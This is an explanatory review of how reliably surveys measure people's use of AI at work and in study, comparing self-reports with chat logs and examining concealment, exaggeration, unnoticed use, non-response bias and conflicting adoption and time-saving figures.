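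Some of these errors may come from the labels. The AI model agreed with each of two human annotators on just under three-quarters of a test sample, and participants may have understood the roles differently. Afterwards, 92% of participants agreed that the analysis reflected their use, but they had just seen it illustrated with their own messages, so their agreement is weak evidence that it was accurate. The study also excludes coding, factual questions and business writing, which make up much of AI use at work.

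The learning experiment covers more ordinary tasks. Contractor and Reyes compared the purposes students reported with those an AI model identified in their ChatGPT logs.

| Purpose | Students who reported it | Students whose logs contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 46% | 56% |
| Drafting text | 17% | 29% |
| Editing text | 14% | 23% |

Students' reports fell short of the logs by about a fifth for explaining concepts and by about two-fifths for drafting and editing. Embarrassment may be one reason, since having AI write an essay often counts as cheating, although the rules allowed it here. Students may also have remembered only the main thing they used AI for. Differing definitions may explain some of the gap, because a model can label a single request as editing when the student wouldn't consider it worth mentioning.

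Voncken's thesis also suggests that people leave out some of their uses. The median survey respondent named two broad kinds of task, while the median donated history contained four. Coding was about 38 percentage points less common in the survey answers than in the logs, and language help and translation about 42 points less. Prompts also appeared longer in the survey answers, with short paragraphs far more common than in the logs and one-sentence prompts much less common. Part of the difference may arise because the survey asked what people usually do and because the automatic task labels were only moderately accurate.

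Short, trivial requests may be especially easy to overlook. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked one group of people whether they would rather do a set of simple tasks alone or with AI, and had another group do the tasks with a chatbot available. The first group chose AI for 33% of the tasks, but the second used it for 47%. For five of the tasks, including adding 27 and 56, an average of 2.3% of people said they would want AI's help, but between 21% and 54% of those doing them used it.

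These were preferences stated in advance by different people, so they don't show how accurately anyone remembers last week's AI use. Having a chatbot at hand may also have encouraged people to use it. But the results suggest that people use AI for small things they don't think of as jobs for AI, and a survey question about tasks is likely to miss those uses.

A survey can contain such errors and still appear to agree with the logs. In a separate survey, Contractor and Reyes (2026, *Generative AI in Higher Education*) asked 634 Middlebury students how often they used AI for each of ten tasks. Among those who used AI, 85% used it to explain concepts, 79% to summarise texts, 51% to edit essay drafts and 25% to write essays.

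Contractor and Reyes had no logs for these students, so they compared the students' answers with two published studies of other people's logs. In the first, a study of academic conversations with Claude, 39% of conversations involved practice questions, editing essays or summarising material, and 34% involved technical explanations or solutions for assignments. The second, *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), analyses the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at a public university, who used it most often to seek information and next most often to generate content. Contractor and Reyes conclude from the similarity between the answers and the logs that social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, is unlikely to fully explain their results.

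The comparison can't support much more than this cautious conclusion. The Claude study counts conversations rather than students, and most of the Middlebury students used ChatGPT. The 36 undergraduates volunteered their histories, which end in January 2024, almost a year before the survey began.

In the learning experiment, self-reports and logs both ranked explaining first, drafting second and editing third, but the self-reports greatly understated drafting. A survey can therefore rank the uses correctly and still understate how often AI does the work itself, which matters most for forecasting automation.

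Reports and logs from the same people may still measure different things. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, surveyed 300 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories. Of these, 71% said they used ChatGPT for learning and education, but the most common topic in their histories was health, at 10.1% of conversations. Both figures could be right, because the 71% is a share of people rather than conversations.

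### Who shares their logs

Most of these studies depend on people handing over their records, and few people are willing to do so. Of the 932 people who started the screening survey for Cheng and colleagues, 139 qualified and 52 finished the study. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity on ChatGPT. Their sample was 61% male and 83% under 45, and 30% paid for a subscription.

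Donors can also differ in less obvious ways. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who donated their chats with AI companions were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) notes that people who say they are willing to donate don't always do so, and that donation rates differ between platforms. Sehgal and colleagues asked 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories to donate their Prolific records too. Somewhat reassuringly, those who declined used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed.

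Samples of regular users misrepresent how accurately the whole population reports its AI use. They leave out light users, who may be especially likely to round up, so they could miss an upward bias in a national survey. They also contain a narrower range of use, which lowers the correlation between reports and logs even if the errors stay the same size. More than three-quarters of the donors in the study by Sehgal and colleagues also used another AI service more than once a month, and their ChatGPT histories don't show that use.

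The learning experiment avoids most of these problems, because Contractor and Reyes supplied the ChatGPT accounts and didn't mention AI when they recruited students. But it covers only 35 minutes of use at one college.

### No matched records from workplaces

A search found no studies that match individual employees' answers about their AI use to logs from their workplace software or coding tools. The closest was *Evolving with AI* (2026), which compares developers' survey answers with logs from their code editors, but looks at changes in how they work rather than how much they use AI. For example, 53% of respondents reported no change in how often they switched between activities, 26% reported an increase and 21% a decrease. In the logs, developers who used AI returned to their code editor slightly more often over time, while those who didn't returned slightly less often.

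Access to the data is probably the main obstacle. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), researchers can use telemetry when they closely control how people get the tool, as they do at the companies that make it. Those companies could already run a validation study. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) surveyed ChatGPT users with an 11-question pop-up and linked their answers to their conversations. The questions were mainly about whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion. If the survey had included a question about hours of use in the past week, the same method could have tested how accurately people report them.

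Forecasts of automation depend on workers' answers that haven't been checked against usage records, including those behind the estimate that AI assists 6.3% of US work hours. Workers may answer more accurately than students or paid survey-takers if they use AI for a few definite tasks. They may answer less accurately if they switch between a chatbot, office software and a coding agent all day, or if they worry about what their employer will think. Without matched records, researchers can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low, or by how much.

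## What biases push reported AI use up or down?

People underreport their AI use when they are ashamed of it or don't notice that they are using AI. Some overreport it because they feel pressure to look up to date at work, and keen users are more willing to answer surveys about AI, which also pushes the figures up. People also misremember how much they use it. Researchers haven't measured any of these biases well enough to correct a survey by a fixed amount, and several are changing as AI becomes normal at work.

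Social desirability bias can push reported AI use up or down, depending on which answer looks good. A student whose teacher bans AI has a reason to deny using it, while an employee whose manager rewards AI use has a reason to claim it. An anonymous survey removes the fear of punishment, but people may still adjust their answers to protect their self-image.

### Concealment

In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) tested whether students conceal their AI use by anonymously surveying 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own use and their peers' use. Students may be franker about their peers because they have little reason to protect a typical classmate. All the respondents belong to the same student body, so the two sets of answers should roughly agree if students are honest and well informed. But 60% said they used AI themselves, while 90% said their peers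 did. The most common answer for their own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for peers was four to five days.

In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas puts the true share of students who used AI close to 90%, but accepts that only records from students' computers could settle the question. If Imas is right, a third of the students who used AI denied it.

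The evidence that shame causes the gap is weaker than the evidence that the gap exists. In a second survey, the researchers described the gap to 98 undergraduates and asked them to explain it. Many said that admitting to AI use makes a student look lazy or unable to do the work, but they could be wrong about the cause. The Hechinger Report suggests that students may also overestimate their peers' use because they see ChatGPT open on laptops all over campus. Students often overestimate their peers' drinking in a similar way.

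The peer question may also have inflated the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of students believed that the average student used AI. If 60% of students on a campus use AI, then the average student uses it, and every respondent could truthfully say yes. This doesn't explain the gap in days per week. At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes found almost no gap. Students' guesses about their peers averaged 64.5%, and the comparable figure from students' own answers was 62.0%.

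A list experiment, like the one Sehgal and colleagues ran on Prolific, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what students know about each other. Nguyen and Goto ran one with 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates in May 2023 (*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, 2024). Students given a list of four harmless statements said that an average of 1.821 applied to them. The average was 2.058 among students whose list also included a statement about having used ChatGPT to cheat in assignments or tests, which implies that about 23.7% had done so. When asked directly, only 9.6% of the students with the shorter list said they had.

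The two methods differ by 14 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 28, so the true gap could be tiny or twice as large. Both methods gave almost the same share of students who intended to cheat with ChatGPT in future (21.6% and 22.5%). Students seem to have hidden past cheating, which the university could punish, including by expelling repeat offenders, but not their intentions to cheat later.

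Both results concern cheating, which students hid long before ChatGPT. The Cheat Sheet's *Research* mentions an Australian study in which two and a half times as many students admitted to submitting ghost-written assignments when they had an incentive to be truthful. The Prolific list experiment suggests that people conceal AI use less where it carries less stigma. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that indirect methods can confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive.

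People often hide AI use from some audiences but not others. The computing students interviewed for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) closed tabs or dimmed their screens, especially near authority figures, but 8 of the 19 felt comfortable telling close friends or people who used AI openly.

Many workers also keep their AI use from their employers, although the share depends on what counts as hiding it:

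- In a survey of 48,340 people by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 57% of employees admitted to hiding their AI use and presenting its output as their own, according to Business Insider's *Researchers asked almost 50,000 people how they use AI*. That figure combines two different behaviours.
- The payroll company Gusto found that 45% of US employees had used AI at work without telling their supervisors, as EMARKETER's *Workers wary of AI but rely on it daily* reports.
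- In a survey for the chatbot company Use.AI, 39% had submitted AI-assisted work without mentioning it. Euronews' *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* (2026) points out that most workplaces don't require anyone to.
- Among the AI users in Novoresume's *The AI Workplace Audit*, 21.6% said their manager had no idea how much they used it and 7.6% had lied when asked, but only 1% said they actively hid it.

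In a survey by Slingshot, 45% of employees kept their AI use quiet, though not always to conceal it. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* reports that the youngest often feared being judged, while many older workers saw no need to mention it.

None of these surveys shows how much concealment lowers a national adoption figure, because they identify only the people willing to tell a researcher that they hide their AI use from a manager. The bias is probably larger when the employer runs the survey or when staff suspect their employer will see their answers. Concealment can also affect a company's own records, which miss work done through personal chatbot accounts if they cover only official ones. *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an MIT study in which employees at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts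 for work, while only 40% of the companies had official subscriptions.

Workers have good reasons to be careful about disclosing AI use. In *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, the software company Atlassian describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 US knowledge workers judged a hypothetical colleague's work. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI*, describes experiments in which supervisors trusted an employee's report 68% of the time when the employee hadn't used AI and 24% of the time when the employee had. The penalty also appeared at workplaces that encourage AI use.

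### Display

Workers have a reason to overstate their AI use when their employers reward it. Several companies have surveyed workers about this, but most of their questions are about skill rather than use.

GCheck, a background-check company, surveyed 1,500 full-time US workers in April 2026. 63% said they had exaggerated or lied about their AI skills to appear more capable, and 64% said their employer had never tried to verify such claims. GCheck calls this an "AI Skills Bubble", but it has an obvious interest in finding one because its business is checking job applicants' claims.

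PCWPlus' *A dolgozók úgy tesznek, mintha használnák az AI-t, hogy lenyűgözzék a főnöküket* describes a survey of 1,000 full-time US employees that the analytics company Visier helped to run. In the survey, 48% admitted exaggerating how much they use AI or how well they understand it. The 48% would include anyone who exaggerated only their understanding, even if they reported their use accurately.

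Questions about pretending to use AI produce much lower figures. The recruitment firm Howdy.com found that one in six employees lie about using it, according to TechRadar's *You may lose your job to an engineer who uses AI*. Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work* (2026) reports a survey that asked 918 US workers whether they had ever told someone at work that they "used AI for a task when you had really done it yourself". About 10% said they had, but only 2% said they had done so many times. When the same survey let people choose any of several ways of resisting AI from a list, only 4% chose claiming to have used it when they hadn't. The direct question therefore found more than twice as much pretence as the list.

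Occasional false claims of this kind probably add little to adoption figures, because many of the people who make them also use AI for other tasks. The claims are more likely to inflate answers about how much people use AI and how much it helps. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees are lying about how much AI has helped them.

Some people may exaggerate their AI use in one setting and play AI down in another. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports that 24% of respondents in GCheck's survey had dismissed AI tools as useless even when the tools helped. Omni Calculator found that 26% of workers had avoided or refused AI for a task without telling their manager or team. Among senior leaders, 40% had done this, yet 49% used AI every day, the highest share of any level. Exaggeration and concealment depend on who is asking and what the question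 is about, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

The figures also depend on who answers for a company. Human Resources Director's *Leaders see AI success, workers see friction* (2026) describes research by Asana, which sells work-management software. Leaders in the research thought AI was working far better than their staff did, and the gap was nearly twice as wide in large organisations. Some leaders may be defending a decision to buy AI tools, while others may be too far from the work to see the problems.

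Using AI for show can distort logs as well as surveys. IT Brew's *Developers fear performance evaluations based on AI data* reports that 54% of developers in a survey for the software company Harness feared performance reviews linked to their AI use. A developer who expects such a review can send a chatbot pointless requests, which the log will correctly record as use. *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss* (Cawley, 2026) reports that many developers already use AI for show. Replacing self-reports with telemetry wouldn't remove this bias, and could make it worse if staff know that the company is tracking their use.

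If there are no logs to check self-reported use against, a survey could ask workers about both their own AI use and their colleagues', as Ling and colleagues did with students. Imas expects the gap between the two answers to reverse where the norm favours AI, with people reporting more use for themselves than for others.

### Unnoticed use

People can underreport AI use without meaning to, because much of it doesn't feel like using AI. A search engine may put an AI summary above its results, an email program may finish a sentence, and a code editor may suggest the next line. Indeemo's *Why nobody can tell you how they use AI* adds that even opening a chatbot is a minor event, like reaching for a light switch. Many AI tools also look alike, so people may not remember which one they used. Indeemo sells research services as an alternative to ordinary surveys, so it has an interest in pointing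 out their flaws, but the mechanism is plausible.

A question's wording determines how much of this use it picks up. In *Survey all day*, cants collects examples from published surveys, including "Have you ever used ChatGPT?", "How frequently do you use any GenAI tool at work?" and "How often have you used AI tools in the past 12 months?" Someone who uses only Google's Gemini should answer no to the first question but report use in the other two. Someone who only accepts suggestions from a code editor might reasonably report either some use or none in those two.

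Suppose that in a group of 100 workers, 33 use ChatGPT, 7 use only other chatbots, and 20 use only the AI features in their search engine or office software. Even if everyone answered honestly, the number reporting AI use would be 33 for a question about ChatGPT, 40 for a question about chatbots, and possibly 60 for a question that listed search summaries and suggested text as examples.

Naming products in a survey question helps people remember what they have used and shows them what the researchers count as AI. But a list can miss use of products it leaves out, and some people may tick a familiar name without having used the product. When Contractor and Reyes surveyed Middlebury students in the winter of 2024–25, 88.1% of AI users had used the free version of ChatGPT, so a question about ChatGPT alone would have missed at most about 12% of them. It would miss more in a workplace where people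 mainly use an assistant built into their office software.

Adding new products to a survey's list can also raise reported adoption even if nobody has changed their behaviour. If the list stays the same, the survey can understate adoption because it misses people who move to newer products.

### Who answers

Surveys often overstate AI use because the people who answer them use more AI than those who don't. Opt-in panels are especially likely to have this problem because people who sign up to take surveys online are comfortable online and often do the surveys for money. Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that 34% of participants on a popular survey platform used AI to help answer open-ended questions, which also made their answers more alike and more positive.

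Omni Calculator surveyed workers recruited through Prolific, an online panel, and about 80% of them had used AI for work in the past 30 days. Gallup found that only half of US workers had used AI at work at least a few times in a year, according to *AI at Work, Quantified*. A survey covering a year should find more users than one covering a month, so the difference between the samples is probably larger than it looks. Omni Calculator balanced its sample to match US Census proportions, but this can't correct for panel members using more AI than other people of the same age and sex.

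Probability-based panels reduce self-selection because people can join only if invited. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* used an Ipsos panel that recruits from a sample of home addresses. People who are invited can still refuse.

Some surveys exclude non-users. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) included only people who had used AI in their job within the past year. From this sample, Sonar, which sells software for checking code, reports that AI accounts for 42% of committed code. If one developer in five had used no AI and wrote as much code as the others, the share for all developers would be 0.8 × 42% ≈ 34%. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) also bases its analysis of time saved on 8,989 regular AI users. Such figures may be accurate for users but are misleading when a forecaster applies them to the whole workforce.

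Even a survey that invites everyone can overrepresent AI users. Suppose 40% of a workforce uses AI, and users are twice as likely as non-users to answer a survey about it. About 57% of respondents would then be users.

| | Use AI | Don't use AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers invited | 40,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Share who answer | 3% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Answers received | 1,200 | 900 | 2,100 |
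| Share of answers | 57% | 43% | 100% |

The survey reports 57% adoption, 17 percentage points too high, although everyone answered truthfully. In general, if the true adoption rate is *a* and users are *k* times as likely to answer as non-users, the reported rate is:

reported adoption = *ka* / (*ka* + 1 − *a*)

Inviting a million workers would give the same 57% with a smaller margin of error, because the formula doesn't include the number of invitations. Weighting by age wouldn't help either if users in every age group were twice as likely as non-users to answer. A high response rate, however, limits how large *k* can be. If 90% of the workforce answered, the survey would report at most 44%, which would happen if all 40,000 users and 50,000 non-users answered.

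Contractor and Reyes surveyed Middlebury students and got answers from 26.8% of them. Of those respondents, 82.7% reported using AI during the semester. In a student newspaper's survey, which 37% of students answered, the figure was 85.2%. The agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend much on the design of either survey. But if AI users were more likely than non-users to answer both surveys, the two figures could be too high by similar amounts. If users had been twice as likely as non-users to answer the first survey, true adoption would have been about 71%.

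### How the biases change over time

Bias in reported AI use can leave the trend roughly intact if it stays constant, but it can create a false trend if it changes. Suppose half of all workers use AI in two successive years, and the share of users who admit it rises from 70% to 90%. Reported adoption rises from 35% to 45%, which a forecaster would mistake for rapid growth.

Concealment is probably fading, at least among students. Imas expects the shaming of AI users to last only for the short to medium term and compares AI to calculators, which students now use without embarrassment where the rules allow them. The experiments on trust and disclosure suggest that concealment may last longer at work. Cawley (2026) reports in *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses* that it continued in November 2026.

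Workers' tendency to show off with AI is harder to track. WalkMe, which sells software that helps staff adopt new tools, had the polling firm Propeller Insights survey 2,037 working US adults in 2026. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share who admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting fell from 45.2% to 28.3% in a year, while the share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% to 32.5%. These figures are also self-reported, so part of the fall could come from people becoming less willing to admit it. 90% of workers now feel confident using AI, although only 24.6% say it works on the first try. Workers who sincerely overrate their skill may give answers just as inflated as those who pretend.

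The overall bias can change direction. Lichtenberg describes a shift from workers secretly using chatbots to workers quietly refusing to use the tools their employers require. Hidden use makes the reported figure too low and hidden refusal makes it too high, so reported use will grow faster than actual use while a workplace moves from the first to the second.

If AI users are more likely than non-users to answer a survey, the results can misstate growth in adoption even when both groups' response rates stay constant. If users remain twice as likely to answer, a true rise from 10% to 20% appears as a rise from 18% to 33%, while a rise from 80% to 90% appears as one from 89% to 95%. Reported growth would therefore be too high early on and too low later. If the topic's novelty also fades, and users go from twice as likely to answer to 1.5 times as likely while true adoption rises from 40% to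 50%, reported adoption rises only from 57% to 60%.

| Bias | Direction | Best evidence of size | Stable or likely to drift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Down | 60% own use against 90% for peers at Chicago; almost no gap at Middlebury | Likely to shrink as stigma fades, making growth look too fast |
| Display | Up, mainly for intensity and benefits | 10% of workers have claimed AI did a task they did themselves | Likely to grow where employers require or reward AI use |
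| Unnoticed use | Down | No good estimate; depends heavily on wording | Likely to grow as more software includes AI, with jumps when questions change |
| Opt-in panels | Up | About 80% monthly use on Prolific, against 50% yearly use in a Gallup poll | Likely to shrink as other people adopt AI |
| Surveys of AI users only | Up, if applied to everyone | A 42% share of code becomes 34% if a fifth of developers use no AI | Likely to shrink as fewer people remain non-users, though new light users may lower the average |
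| Unequal response rates | Usually up | 40% becomes 57% if users are twice as likely to answer | Likely to drift as AI becomes less of a novelty |

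## Why do surveys of AI use at work give such different figures?

Surveys of AI use at work give different figures mostly because they count different things. Surveys of American workers agree closely once they refer to the same period. Business surveys still disagree after accounting for different definitions, and so do surveys of the hours AI saves.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys that put US adoption in late 2025 at 18%, 41% and 78%. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey measures the share of businesses that use AI (18%). The Real-Time Population Survey measures the share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs (41%). The Atlanta Fed's survey of executives measures the share of the labour force employed at firms that use AI (78%). *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) argues that all three can be right.

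Six surveys with results published in 2026 give figures from 25% to 69%. *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (The Common Sense, 2026) reports Gallup's results, and the *GenAI Adoption Tracker* (Harvard University) has the latest wave of the Real-Time Population Survey. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) reproduces the Census Bureau's business figures. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries, and the Atlanta Fed ran the American part.

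| Survey | Population | Unit | Reference period | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern University, summer 2026 | 20,275 workers among 38,375 US adults | Worker | At least monthly | AI for own work | 45% |
| Gallup, early 2026 | 23,717 employed US adults | Worker | At least a few times a year | AI in own role | 50% |
| Census Bureau household survey, March 2026 | US workers | Worker | None stated | AI for any of 11 job tasks | 55% |
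| Real-Time Population Survey, August 2026 | Employed Americans aged 18–64 | Worker | None stated | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | 40.5% |
| Census Bureau business survey, late October 2026 | US businesses with employees | Firm | Past two weeks | AI in any business function | 25.0% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, November 2025 to January 2026 | Executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Firm | Currently | The firm uses AI | 69% |

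Yotzov and colleagues also report that the executives themselves use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. This figure is easy to mistake for their staff's average.

### How often counts as use

The surveys of workers are broadly consistent when sorted by how often people use AI. In the Northeastern survey by Lazer and colleagues, 55% of workers had used AI at some point, including 10% who had tried it only once or twice. The U.S. Census Bureau's household survey also found that 55% had used it. Of those, 70% had used it in the past week and 24% had used it every day, or about 39% and 13% of all workers.

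| Frequency | Share of US workers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Ever | 55% | Northeastern; Census household survey |
| At least a few times a year | 50% | Gallup |
| At least monthly | 45% | Northeastern |
| In the past week | 39% | Census household survey; Real-Time Population Survey, second quarter of 2026 |
| At least a few times a week | 28% | Gallup |
| Daily | 12–13% | Gallup; Census household survey; Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 |

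The period a survey asks about can alone change the figure by a factor of four, so a newspaper could truthfully report that 55% of workers use AI or that 13% do.

Lazer and colleagues recruited from online panels with quotas instead of drawing a random sample, yet their figure for ever having used AI matches the government's. This suggests that their respondents were reasonably representative. It is weaker evidence that people answered accurately, because every figure in the table is self-reported and all of them could share the same bias.

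The Real-Time Population Survey asks only about generative AI, while the Census household survey also mentions machine learning and voice recognition as examples. This difference seems to have little effect on the figures, perhaps because most people think of chatbots whichever term they read.

### From one firm in ten to three in four

Business surveys are sensitive to wording. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. It then changed the question to ask about use in "any of its business functions", and measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) treats this as a natural experiment, since actual use can't have risen that much in a few weeks. Businesses were now reporting AI use in marketing, administration and finance, which the old question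 left out.

The new wording may still miss a lot of AI use. In Europe, where the official survey asks about eight specific technologies, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it for production. Applying that ratio to the 7% of US firms that used AI for production in early 2025 gives about 34%, twice what the Census Bureau found with its broader question. The ratio may not hold in the United States, but respondents probably recall fewer uses when asked a general question with a few examples than when given a list of technologies.

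Changing the name of the technology had much less effect than changing the scope of the question. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes how, after an executive order, the Bureau began asking in October 2026 about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Measured adoption went from 24.6% to 24.2%, then to 25.0% two weeks later. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses now don't know whether they use the technology, compared with 10–11% in late 2025, but nobody has shown that the new name is the cause. Excluding these businesses would raise measured adoption from 25% to 29%.

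The figures also depend on how a survey treats company size. Only 0.9% of US firms have 250 or more employees, so a survey that counts every firm equally mostly describes small businesses. But those larger firms employ 56% of workers and use AI more than smaller firms do. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighted the Census Bureau's answers by employment, so that a firm with 1,000 staff counts 100 times as much as a firm with ten. They also used a separate question about whether workers at the firm use AI for their tasks.

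| Definition | Adoption in late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Firm uses AI to produce goods or services | 10% |
| Firm uses AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Workers at the firm use AI for tasks, weighted by employment | 41% |
| Executive reports that the firm uses AI, weighted by employment | 78% |

The employment-weighted figures suggest that differences in sampling and in the unit counted are not the biggest reason for the gap between 18% and 78%, although Allen expected them to be. Weighting by employment closes only 14 of the 60 points. Bonney and colleagues found that some firms use AI in a business function without workers using it for tasks, and that others do the reverse. Even if no firm did both, counting both kinds of use would bring the weighted figure to only 73%, still below 78%.

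The rest of the gap must come from differences in the questions and in who answers them. Executives may know more about their firm's AI use than whoever fills in a government form, or they may want their firm to look modern. Respondents to the Census survey may also assume that the question covers only substantial use. Only about one in ten businesses contacted for that survey respond, so those that do may be unusual.

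The Census figures are also hard to reconcile with what workers report. If 41% of employees work at firms where anyone uses AI for tasks, the share of employees who use it should be well below 41%, because not everyone at those firms does. Yet the Real-Time Population Survey put that share at 41% in the same season. That survey includes government employees, whom the business survey excludes, but they would have to use AI far more than other workers to explain the match. More likely, some businesses don't know what their staff do, some workers overstate their use, or both. Brown is right that the three headline figures measure different things, but the different definitions don't fully explain the conflict.

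Payment records don't depend on anyone's memory, but they are also an imperfect measure of AI use. Benaich (2026) reports in *AI adoption in 2026* that 55.9% of the US businesses in the payment company Ramp's data paid for an AI product in September 2026. Ramp's customers may be unusually keen on new software, and a business may pay for a product that its workers don't use. For forecasters who need the share of people using AI, the worker surveys are a better starting point, and the Census business series is useful mainly for trends over periods when its wording didn't change.

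### The hours that a few workers report

Using AI doesn't always save time. In Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, workers reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and 53% of the tasks where it did most or all of the work. In the Northeastern survey, 45% of workers use AI at least monthly, but only 33% say it saves them an hour or more a week.

The 9% of workers who report saving eight hours or more account for over half of the total. Suppose that in a group of 100 workers, nine report saving 12 hours each and another 24 report 3.5 hours each. These hours are invented, but the group sizes match the survey. Changing the nine workers' answers has a large effect:

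| | Nine largest savers | Other 24 savers | Total hours | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 108 | 84 | 192 | |
| Largest savers' answers halved | 54 | 84 | 138 | −28% |
| Other savers' answers halved | 108 | 42 | 150 | −22% |
| No answer above five hours | 45 | 84 | 129 | −33% |

The total falls by the top group's share of the hours multiplied by the proportion removed from its answers. The nine people in the top group reported 56% of the hours, so halving their answers cuts the total by 28%, while halving the other 24 people's answers would cut it by 22%. The median among savers stays at 3.5 hours when the top answers are halved or capped, so a stable median doesn't show that the total is reliable.

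The time savings workers report are even more concentrated when measured in money. When Lazer and colleagues valued each saved hour by household income, the 10% of workers whose saved time was worth most accounted for 68% of the total value. An estimate of AI's economic value based on these answers therefore depends mostly on well-paid people who report saving very large amounts of time.

In other surveys, fewer people report large time savings. One in five monthly users in the Northeastern survey reported saving at least eight hours a week. In the Census household survey, only 15% of people who had used AI in the past week said it saved them more than four hours. Because the Census figure covers only people who had used AI that week, it should show a larger share with large savings than a figure for monthly users.

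The surveys' estimates of total time saved also conflict. If everyone in the Northeastern survey saved only the minimum for their group, eight hours for the 9% and one hour for the other 24%, the average would be 0.96 hours per worker, or 2.4% of a 40-hour week. That minimum is above the Real-Time Population Survey's central estimate of 2.1% for August 2026, and the Northeastern survey's actual figure is probably much higher.

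The answer format may explain part of the difference. Bick and colleagues ask respondents to the Real-Time Population Survey to choose from time bands, the highest of which is "more than 4" hours. This top band hides both very large real savings and careless answers, and the researchers must assign a value to everyone in it. Different samples are a less likely explanation, because the surveys agree closely on the share of workers who use AI.

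Surveys of an AI company's customers report even larger time savings. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025) reports an average of 40 to 60 minutes a day among 9,000 workers at 100 companies. Over a five-day week, that is 3.3 to 5 hours, about twice what the average weekly user in the Real-Time Population Survey reports. OpenAI surveyed companies that had chosen to buy its products, so the result doesn't apply to workers in general.

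### Executives' experience and their forecasts

Executives report much smaller effects than workers' time savings might suggest. Yotzov and colleagues found that over 90% of executives saw no effect of AI on employment at their own firm in the past three years, and 89% saw none on productivity, measured as sales per employee. Both groups could be right, because workers may spend the saved time on other things or do better work that doesn't raise sales. Even if a 2% saving in hours did raise sales per employee by 2%, an executive could easily miss it among normal fluctuations in sales. So the executives' answers are good evidence against large gains so far, but weak evidence against small ones.

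The same executives expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.25%. American employees, who answered the same questions, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives know more about hiring plans but may want to sound ambitious about efficiency, while employees have a reason to hope their jobs are safe. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) describes a similar divide over whether AI has shortened the working day.

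Businesses have predicted their own adoption well. Around the end of 2025, the Census Bureau's respondents expected 22% of firms to be using AI within six months, and in early July 2026, 21.5% were. But firms have far less control over how AI affects their productivity than over whether they adopt it.

Reported effects on employment have hardly changed as adoption has grown. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares two rounds of a Census Bureau question on whether AI had changed a business's total employment. In early 2024, 94.6% of businesses reported no change, and two years later 95.7% did. The rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. The executives' forecast of larger effects therefore departs from their experience so far. It could still be right, because AI could improve faster than firms' past experience suggests, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the effects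 have begun.

### What one company can learn from asking its staff

Company surveys often have even less to check their answers against. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes one at a software organisation, where a staff member interviewed colleagues from eleven teams between July and September 2026. The survey collected 98 scored interviews but no usage logs. Respondents rated how often they used AI from 0 to 5, and Verì counted a 4 or 5 as frequent use.

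On the standard form, 36 of 65 people (55.4%) were frequent users. On a different form, which only one team received, 31 of 33 people (93.9%) were. The top score meant "Most working days" on the standard form and "More times / Days" on the other. Because no other team used the second form, it is unclear whether that team used AI more or the form drew higher scores. Combining all the interviews gives 68.4%, but this figure mixes two scales.

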